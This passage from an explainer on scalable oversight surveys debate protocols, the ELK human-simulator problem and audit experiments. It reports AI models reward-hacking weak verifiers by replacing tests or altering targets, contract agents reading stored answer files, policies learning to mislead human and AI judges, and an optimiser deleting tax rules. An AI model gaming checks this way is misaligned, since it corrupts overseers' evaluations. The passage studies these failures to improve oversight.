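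| Answers checked | Doctors' estimate (95% margin) | Does the range include the true 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% ± 3.3 points | yes |
| 10,000 | 3% ± 0.3 points | no |
| 1 million | 3% ± 0.03 points | no |

If b is the error that all the auditors share and s is the standard deviation of a single check, the typical error of an audit of n answers is √(b² + s²/n). More checks shrink the second term but don't reduce b, which is two percentage points here. The small audit's margin of error is wide enough to include the true value, but the large audit's is too narrow to include it.

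Asking more doctors about each answer can make errors more likely. If a misleading answer has a 60% chance of convincing each doctor independently, a majority of 101 doctors will accept it 98% of the time.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training adds to the problem, because optimisation concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In the example, if training removed every error the doctors could recognise, the measured failure rate would fall to zero, but about 2% of answers would still be bad.

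Yudkowsky made the general case in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. A model that learns perfectly from the ratings therefore learns which bad outputs people will rate highly. He adds that people cannot avoid this by working out an output's consequences in advance, because a plan worth requesting from a superior system will rely on facts they do not know. If people can foresee every effect of a system's plan, he argues, the system is much weaker than they are in that field.

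### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a concrete example of how human checks can fail. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A prediction model predicts what the vault's camera will show for each possible sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose video looks good to people. Some videos look good because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has replaced it with a fake. To predict the second kind correctly, the prediction model must represent the swap in some form.

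The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases that people are able to label. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases:

- The direct translator converts what the prediction model has worked out into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

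If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers, so no audit on such cases can tell them apart. They differ only when the diamond is swapped in a way people can't detect, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Labelling mistakes make the wrong reporter look better. If people label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and agrees with every label, while the direct translator agrees with 99.8% of them. The simulator would therefore score higher in both training and a judge audit. With ten times as many labels at the same error rate, the translator would disagree with 200 labels instead of 20.

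Auditors can do better if they have information that the simulated observer lacks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the cases truthfully. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. However, a reporter could still pass by imitating a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a human might think of. That reporter would miss tricks that depend on knowledge no human has. ARC's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the prediction model's internal state. A reporter that simulates a human observer could pass this test by using that state as a source of random numbers.

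These arguments concern the worst case. ARC rejects a training method if it finds one plausible way the method could fail, so its report shows that human simulators are possible but not how often training would produce them.

### Debate

The main reply to the pessimists is that people can often check work they could not have produced. Someone who could not factor a 617-digit number can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors. A novice who could not choose a good move in the board game Go can still count the final score.

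Checking that nothing is wrong is harder than confirming a particular flaw, because one example can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second model look for the flaws. The two models argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

In one of their examples, the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,024. The correct answer is 172, but a model called Alice outputs 173.

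1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says that there are 97 primes up to 512 and 76 above it. The judge confirms that these add up to 173.
2. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the upper half contains only 75 primes, so he challenges that count.
3. Alice divides the upper half in the same way, and Bob again challenges the part with the false count.
4. After ten divisions, a single number is left, such as 1,003. Alice has to maintain that it is prime. The judge tests it, finds that it equals 17 × 59, and declares Bob the winner.

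The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. Narrowing a range of a billion numbers to one would take only 30 halvings. If Alice had given the true count throughout, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

The same approach can work in ordinary language. In another of the paper's examples, one model recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate has narrowed to a claim about the passport service, so the judge need not compare every advantage of the two places.

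Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between two models that play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one model, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a short, checkable proof. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. With real models, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

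People cannot judge every debate either, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict human verdicts. The reward model is again a judge that needs auditing, but the audit should be easier because people can judge the final claims in a debate themselves.

Debate also requires two models that really oppose each other. *AGI Ruin* predicts that sufficiently intelligent systems would coordinate instead. If both debaters gain from deceiving the judge, one debater's failure to object is no evidence that the other is right.

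### How few human judgments can suffice

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and can win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob points to one step, and people check only that step, so the number of human judgments doesn't depend on the argument's length.

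A fuller version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. She estimates that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges this step, human raters say whether they agree, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%.

The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in human judgment. If the probability of each verdict changes by up to one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by up to K points. K can be small for a long argument, but it can be as large as the number of steps for a fragile one, in which case the savings in ratings disappear.

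A constant number of ratings can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the constants printed in the protocol imply roughly 20 million ratings to settle a single challenge, because the raters' average must be accurate to within about one part in 600. A version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants. No company could afford the protocol as printed, so the theorem's value is in showing that the human work need not grow with the length of the argument.

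The result also requires that Alice can write out her argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time, and that the debaters predict human verdicts accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat those verdicts as the truth in their proof, so a model that perfectly imitated mistaken doctors would count as honest. They leave open what happens when people are wrong about some of the questions.

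Under stronger assumptions, people need to read even less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows fixed rules. To settle a dispute over a computation with s elementary operations, the judge has to read at most about log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion.

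Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use one untrusted model instead of two debaters because they doubt that real debaters would be equally able and that one of them would be truthful. Their method applies when the conclusion would stay the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human answers behind it were wrong. The model claims to have used certain human answers, and the verifier compares a random sample of them with what people actually say. The most efficient version checks a number of answers proportional to 1/ε, so for a given ε the number is the same whether the model used ten thousand answers or ten million. This version is secure only against models with limited computing power.

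This condition is necessary. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can cover every computation, because when a conclusion depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all. They suggest making conclusions more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. As with the panel of doctors, this does not help with mistakes that most people share.

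### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's reasoning can be short even when the version that people could judge is far too long to produce. The debaters can then explore only a small part of the argument, as they did with the prime numbers, and a dishonest debater can exploit this.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

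A simplified example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime. Alice still claims that it is, and divides her claim into two parts, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. Bob knows that at least one part is false, but he cannot find out which without learning something about the secret factors. He can only guess where to look, however often Alice divides the range.

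The judge cannot solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can establish only arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to remain correct unless they contain many errors.

In the debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to how far off his probability was. The process repeats until human judgment settles the last claim.

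Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but says that they are not all true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an error that she cannot find.

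A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument, by giving each of ten true subclaims a 90% chance of being true and insisting that one of them is false. The protocol therefore favours arguments that do not depend too precisely on each part. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, since a 10% chance of error in each can make it certain that one is wrong.

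Now suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. Even if the errors always occur together in the most damaging way, this requires a 25% chance of error in each of the 40, so ρ is only 4.

The protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. An honest Bob can still win on average against an unstable false argument, but Alice may lose with an unstable true one. If a true argument has no stable version, people will not benefit from the model's knowledge.

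Bob's strategy could also be very large. The proof's limit on its size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, and for ten subclaims this factor is about a billion. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training would have to find a similar strategy another way.

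Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses models as assistants rather than opponents. People first train models on tasks they can evaluate directly, then use those models to help evaluate harder tasks. For example, one assistant might check the doses in a long treatment plan and another might look for drug interactions, and a doctor would use both reports to judge the plan. The reports are hard to combine because the assistants may miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither recursive reward modelling nor debate has a good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

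Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Even if debate and similar methods worked perfectly, they would give people only the knowledge that models can explain with a reasonable amount of computation. A model might learn to predict how proteins fold with far less computation than any model would need to learn to explain why they fold that way. If the vault's AI used such knowledge to replace the diamond, finding an argument that would reveal the swap to a person might take too much computation. Nobody knows how much dangerous knowledge would be like this.

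### When a program can check the work

In mathematics, people sometimes do not need to follow a proof to check it. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof, it does not matter whether a person or a model wrote it, or whether anyone understands it. Lean's checker is not a trained model, so the third premise of the regress does not apply to it.

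People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program always calculates the prescribed dose. A model writes the statement "the prescribed dose minus the calculated dose equals zero" and treats doses as natural numbers. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 100 − 1,000 = 0. The model can then validly prove the statement for a program that calculates ten times the prescribed dose. Rechecking the proof would never reveal the problem, but someone who knows Lean could find it by reading the one-line statement.

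For a harder theorem, the auditor also has to read the definitions that the statement uses, which can be long, but their length does not depend on the length of the proof. An earlier version of the prover-estimator debate paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed. Lean would have rejected the faulty proof, but it could not have checked whether the corrected definition describes the arguments that people ought to trust.

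### How far value judgments resemble proofs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. He is less confident about conceptual work, which people test mainly by thinking about it. He also notes that people rarely judge a colleague's work by its content alone. They usually have some evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well, and such evidence may be harder to get for an AI.

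Judgments about value are closer to conceptual work than to proofs. A program can check whether an answer about a baby's fever gives the right dose for the baby's weight. But nobody can state in Lean what it means for the answer to serve a worried parent well, or how many unnecessary trips to hospital are worth one infection caught early. If people tried to write a formal definition, they would still have to judge for themselves whether it captured what they cared about.

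However, many dangerous outputs may not involve difficult value judgments. In the vault example, everyone agrees that losing the diamond is bad, and people approve the wrong plan only because they lack a fact. ARC focuses on straightforward questions like this and argues that honest answers to them may be enough to deploy AI safely. On this view, oversight mainly has to uncover the facts so that people can apply the values they already have.

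That leaves what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These lack clear criteria, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that researchers can use Lean proofs for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Some value judgments would fit neither class. For example, ten considerations may favour a medical treatment, but the argument for it is not a formal proof, and it is not stable because a single allergy can outweigh all ten. An opponent in the debate who knows about the allergy can mention it. But if nobody is sure whether the patient has one, the debate protocol may reject good treatments along with bad ones.

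### The human judgments at the bottom

All these methods except Lean's proof check eventually rely on human answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, 2025) states the requirement on those answers as the claim that M(H) is safe, where H is the answers people really give, including their inconsistencies and systematic errors, and M is the whole procedure that uses them. The procedure can handle inconsistency by asking often enough, but people repeat a systematic error every time they are asked, so the procedure must reach a safe result despite such errors.

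That is possible even when nobody knows where such errors are, as long as there are not too many of them and the result does not depend on just a few answers. According to Hilton and Irving, both the UK AI Security Institute's sketch of a safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point. One possible source is confirmation bias, which *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, treats as a challenge for scalable oversight in general.

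A low error rate is less reassuring in a debate than in a random audit. Suppose doctors misjudge 1% of the small claims that debates end with. In a random audit, these errors would distort the average by at most one percentage point. But an argument with 500 steps would contain about five claims that the doctors misjudge, and debaters who can predict the doctors' verdicts may know which ones. A dishonest Alice can then win the whole debate by putting her one false step where the doctors will approve it, and a dishonest Bob can win by challenging one true step that they will reject.

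A debate requires so few verdicts that the company could spend an hour checking each one, or consult specialists, but neither would correct a mistaken belief that the whole profession shares.

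## Training experiments with limited audits

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic or programming problem exactly. Researchers can limit how often a training run uses this check, as they would have to limit a doctor's reviews, and count how many audits the run needs without accounting for the doctor's mistakes.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested limited auditing by training two small models. Each model trained on a weak verifier, a test that was easy to run but that the model could cheat. This test stood in for the AI judge. A strong verifier, which was an exact test, supplied ground truth for a limited share of the answers that passed the weak verifier.

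Wong, Engels and Nanda built the first environment from exercises on the programming site LeetCode (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026). Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, writes the answers. An answer can pass the weak verifier by replacing the real tests with its own, but the strong verifier always runs the real tests. The second environment, *Countdown-Code* (2026), is an arithmetic game in which a model with 3 billion parameters must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can pass the weak verifier by changing the target, but the strong verifier uses the original one.

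Both experiments start with a model that already cheats in about a quarter of its answers and train it for 40 more steps. In each LeetCode step, the model writes 16 answers to each of 16 problems. The strong verifier may check 33% of the passing answers in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code.

### Choosing which answers to audit

Random audits pick either single answers or whole groups, where a group is all the answers to one problem. Targeted audits start with the groups in which the fewest answers passed and continue until the budget runs out.

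Targeting matters because the training method scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If one cheat passes and 15 honest answers fail, training makes that cheat much more likely. If almost every answer passes, each passing answer gains little. When k cheats pass in a group of 16 and all other answers fail, each cheat's rescaled score is √(15(16 − k)/(16k)).

In LeetCode, a passing answer earns 3.5, an honest failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. A pass earns 3 points more than an honest failure and a caught cheat 3 points less, so auditing a group that contains only cheats and honest failures reverses every score relative to the group average.

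| Cheats in the group | Score of each uncaught cheat | Change from checking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Targeted audits brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. The next table shows the share of answers that involved cheating in the last ten steps. Each row covers three runs, except the first, which covers one.

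| Audit in LeetCode | Cheating at the end | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Random single answers | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Random groups | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

The targeted audits used about half as many checks because the budget was a share of passing answers, and fewer answers passed once the cheating stopped. They covered about 13% of all the model's answers, which would take a doctor about 110 hours at five minutes an answer. On new problems, models trained with random group audits cheated in 49–62% of answers, compared with at most 0.3% for models trained with targeted audits.

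The deterrence inequality may explain why random audits failed, although it is a simplified calculation that Li and colleagues do not make. For these rewards, it sets a threshold of 50%. If auditors check only 33% of passing answers, a cheat earns about 1.5 on average, three times as much as an honest failure.

The model could attempt a real solution and use the loophole in the same answer. The loophole then made a difference only when the solution was wrong, so a cheat should be compared with an honest failure. On a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, an honest attempt earns 1.7 on average, slightly more than a cheat, but that average includes successes that the model could also have had while using the loophole. The results fit this explanation. After training with random group audits, 84–95% of answers used the loophole, including nearly all the correct ones.

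Targeted audits avoid the threshold by concentrating checks on groups with few passes, where a cheat is almost certain to be caught. A cheat in a group with many passes may not be audited, but it also gains little.

### The penalty and the budget

In experiments by Li and colleagues, whether auditing stopped cheating depended on the score given to caught cheats. When a caught cheat scored 0.5, the same as an honest failure, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes in each step left cheating at 46%. Checking every passing answer still left it at 1%, 8% and 21% in three runs. When a caught cheat scored −2.5, checking every passing answer eliminated cheating in all three runs.

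If every passing answer in a group is a cheat and all of them receive 0.5, the whole group has the same score and contributes nothing to training. A company whose doctors identify every dangerous answer could therefore still fail to train its model to stop giving such answers if it scores them like ordinary failures. The penalty can be small, however. In one run with targeted audits, a score of −0.25 also worked, since rescaling increases the effect of a small penalty.

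The audit budget also had to be large enough. Targeted audits of 20% of passing answers reduced cheating to 0.1–0.3% in two runs, but audits of 10% left it at 40% and 45%. When Li and colleagues used a much heavier penalty of −11.5 at the 10% budget, cheating almost disappeared for about 15 steps and then returned, reaching 45% soon after they extended the run. All the main runs were only 40 steps long, so some of the successes might not last either.

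The minimum budget also depends on how the developer uses the results. In another run at 10%, Li and colleagues roughly tripled the corrections in audited groups, and cheating fell to 0.04%.

The researchers could usually predict whether an audit plan would work. Using about 1,000 problems, they calculated the average push towards cheating that would remain after the planned audits, and predicted success if it was negative. This was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they recorded the prediction in advance. The forecast can require many strong checks. Checking every passing answer on one panel of 1,000 Countdown-Code problems took 5,250, more than three times as many as a targeted training run there.

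### What random audits can achieve

Random audits can work if each caught cheat also counts for the cheats that go uncaught. In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2, an honest failure 0.2 and a caught cheat −0.8, so the deterrence threshold is again a 50% chance of being caught. With a 28% audit rate, random group audits left cheating at 50% in the one run that tested them.

Li and colleagues then divided the correction for each caught cheat by 0.28, which lowered that cheat's score to about −5.9. This made the average score for cheating the same as if the strong verifier had checked everything. The threshold fell to about 14%, well below the audit rate, and cheating fell below 1% in all three runs.

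However, these models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained with targeted audits. The correction had a sound aim, because actually checking every passing answer gave an accuracy within about two points of targeted auditing. The loss seems to come from noise, since a few answers receive very large penalties while similar ones receive none. Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the noise causes the loss.

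Reweighting also required switching off part of the rescaling. With that part on, cheating stayed at 19%. Suppose a group has four cheats and four honest failures, and an audit catches one cheat. The large penalty dominates the group, so the caught cheat scores −2.42, but the three uncaught cheats each score +0.59, higher than the honest failures.

Random audits did much better in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A model with half a billion parameters was trained to replace digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. This method leaves the reward unchanged and adds a separate adjustment that makes errors found in audits less likely. It works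 only if the adjustment outweighs the effect of the reward.

When Li and colleagues adapted the method to Countdown-Code, cheating rose to 65%. They had to modify the method because the original version made the model collapse, so this was not an exact replication. Still, the result means a company cannot rely on an audit rate just because it worked in another setting.

### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

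Some experiments need few labels because their errors are random. *MemReward* (2026) used true labels for only 20% of questions and predictions for the rest, and came close to the results of using true labels for every question. It tested random prediction errors, but not systematic errors or a policy that learns to exploit the predictor.

Wong and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly by training the LeetCode model with monitors that penalised suspected cheating. Some monitors were real AI judges, and others were simulations that reversed the true verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. The simulated monitors prevented cheating as well as or better than real judges whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. With the 90% accurate simulation, a cheat earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the model had no pattern of errors to exploit.

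The policy learned to exploit the real judges' errors. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same answers. Replacing the judge would therefore have recovered only part of the loss.

A better judge can still help. In a medical environment that Wong and colleagues also built, the policy learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses. Using a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers, and easier training problems removed the extra agreement without reducing accuracy. The penalties were based on the judge's verdicts, but the researchers needed physicians' reference answers to know that the change had worked.

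### A judge that prefers convincing answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model judge its own answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each school mathematics question and marked them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made accepted answers more likely than rejected ones. A separate check, hidden from both the judge and the training process, compared the final answers with the answer key.

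After two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's pass rate did not inflate. This suggests that the judge's reward caused the problem, not the training method.

Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning at length to keep its accuracy low. With normal reasoning, accuracy was 76–88%, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's true accuracy shrank to 9–13 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to exploit its judge. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a larger Gemma model, the judge's pass rate became inflated in three of five runs.

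**Panels of judges.** Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. Individually, they accepted 91%, 57% and 92%. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). In the most favourable of three runs, it accepted 55%, barely less than the strictest judge alone. The average across the three runs was 65%.

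The extra eight points measure the judges' shared blind spots, but most of the failure occurred because training made the answers more convincing to each judge separately. Even an independent panel would have accepted almost half of them. The judges already shared many mistakes before training, when the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers. Judging by their individual rates, an independent panel would have accepted about 24%.

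Using the whole panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

Judges share mistakes even when nobody has trained a policy against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

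All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that further human checks are unnecessary.

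Zhou found a more effective remedy, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Telling it to work out the answer for itself before scoring had little effect, and it still accepted 72%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

A judge that reads a convincing answer before solving the problem can easily end up agreeing with it. If the judge first solves the problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate then cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7%. Its actual false-positive rate was 72%, so it was not solving the problems independently, even though it had been told to.

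The 1.2% comes from a small test, where about one of roughly 85 wrong answers was accepted. A larger test of 1,319 questions, in which the judge never saw the policy's answer, gave nearly the same rate. When used as the training reward, this second method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented the inflation but did not improve the policy's accuracy in mathematics.

Committing first also requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a programming test that involved picking the best of 16 answers, it reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion. The method also needs a final answer that the judge can match, but two good replies to, for example, a parent whose baby has a fever may have almost no sentences in common.

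### How few checks reveal a failure

Zhou used 128 hidden checks for many of the measurements. With accuracy near 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/128), or about 3.5 percentage points. The gap between the judge's 94% and the true 20% is more than 20 times the standard error.

Ten checks would have been enough to show that the judge's 94% figure was wrong. If that figure were accurate, the chance of finding five or fewer correct answers among ten would be about one in 6,600. At the true accuracy of 20%, the chance is more than 99%. For the medical company, ten checks would take a doctor less than an hour.

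Small gaps between the true accuracy and the accuracy the judge reports take many more checks to detect. If the true accuracy is 85% and the judge reports 90%, about 460 checks are needed before the gap is three times the standard error. If the judge reports 86%, about 11,500 are needed. A few hidden checks can therefore rule out a collapse in accuracy but not a modest decline.

Better training records cannot replace these checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the complete record, including every answer, reward and adjustment, would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, because training responds only to what the verifier accepts.

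Preventing a failure takes more auditing than detecting it. When the LeetCode experiments began, about 45% of the passing answers that random audits checked were cheats, so five random checks would have found at least one cheat about 95% of the time. Removing the cheating took roughly 800 to 1,400 targeted checks, because the penalties had to outweigh the gain from cheating step after step. A company that detects the problem early may do better to stop training, return to an earlier version of the policy and repair the judge.

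A developer can sometimes predict the failure before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced each of 14 known flaws by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited a flaw, the first one it exploited was the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first flaw in only six. This also explains why the more accurate of two related judges could be less safe. It was right on 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the other judge, but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the other in only one.

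The audit needed 471 problems to test each judge and 4,000 sampled answers to measure how often a starting policy produced the flaws on a given set of problems. However, Lyu and colleagues knew which flaws to look for, and the calculation would leave out any flaw that nobody had listed. They had also planted the flaws in the policy because they were too rare in the original model, where only 19 of 174,760 answers contained any of them.

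### Catching a cheat with one impossible question

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the September 2026 study of self-improving agents, describes similar failures in a working business system. An AI optimiser repeatedly rewrote the instructions for agents that reviewed contracts and kept the versions that scored higher. The agents appeared to get all 47 contract cases right, but they had found stored copies of the expected answers. Without access to those files, they passed only 68.1%.

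One badly written test case exposed the agents' cheating. To pass it, an agent had to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do, yet the agents passed. The author now plants one such impossible case in each test set and investigates any perfect score. This can reveal cheating by methods nobody has thought of. A model that recognised the impossible case could fail it deliberately, though the author has not seen this happen.

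Impossible cases do not detect every kind of failure. In another test, the optimiser found wording that the judge tended to pass, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% while the agents became no better at finding defects. Most of the held-out test sets had only four to eight cases, so one case could move the score by 12 to 25 points. The author treats results from such small sets as a warning sign rather than a measurement.

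Prevention again took more work. Over about 50 rounds of changes, automatic rules and repeated testing rejected or reversed 13. Six of these had passed an AI reviewer but then lowered measured performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

### When the strong check is wrong

Li and colleagues assume that their strong verifier is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy. They warn that training would push the policy towards any blind spots in the verifier. A bad label had this effect in the contract system. A data error marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. An agent lost points for correctly reporting the omission, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

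Under the deterrence inequality, random audits with Li and colleagues' LeetCode rewards must catch more than half of all cheats to make cheating less rewarding than honest failure. If doctors overlook a third of the cheats they examine, the company has to check more than 75% of passing answers, compared with more than 50% if they overlook none. If they overlook half, cheating earns the same average reward as honest failure even when every answer is checked. Training would also favour the cheats that doctors overlook, so the share they miss would probably grow.

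The success rates in these training experiments come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the strong check was always a program that gave exact verdicts instantly, never a person. For fever advice, the company would have to rely on doctors' verdicts or wait for patients' outcomes. Li and colleagues have not tested their method with a strong check that is slow, expensive or sometimes wrong.

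## Experiments with judges weaker than the model

Human evaluators, unlike a program that checks arithmetic, may become less accurate during a training run, because a policy can learn to write wrong answers that people accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with 45 paid evaluators.

In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. The evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, another model of that size wrote a program. The evaluators could run it on their own test cases and had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct.

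Wen and colleagues trained the models to score highly on automatic substitutes for human judgment. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences about chatbot responses. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

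| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed, so a spot check by these evaluators would have shown progress. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They spent slightly longer on each program after training than before, so carelessness doesn't explain this. In both story experiments, they overlooked more than half of the wrong outputs. With that miss rate, even a full audit would fail under Li and colleagues' LeetCode rewards.

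In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and cast doubt on how ordinary this training was. They found that the software had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, which left roughly 87% of the questions unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the stories. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward arguments for sounding right. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

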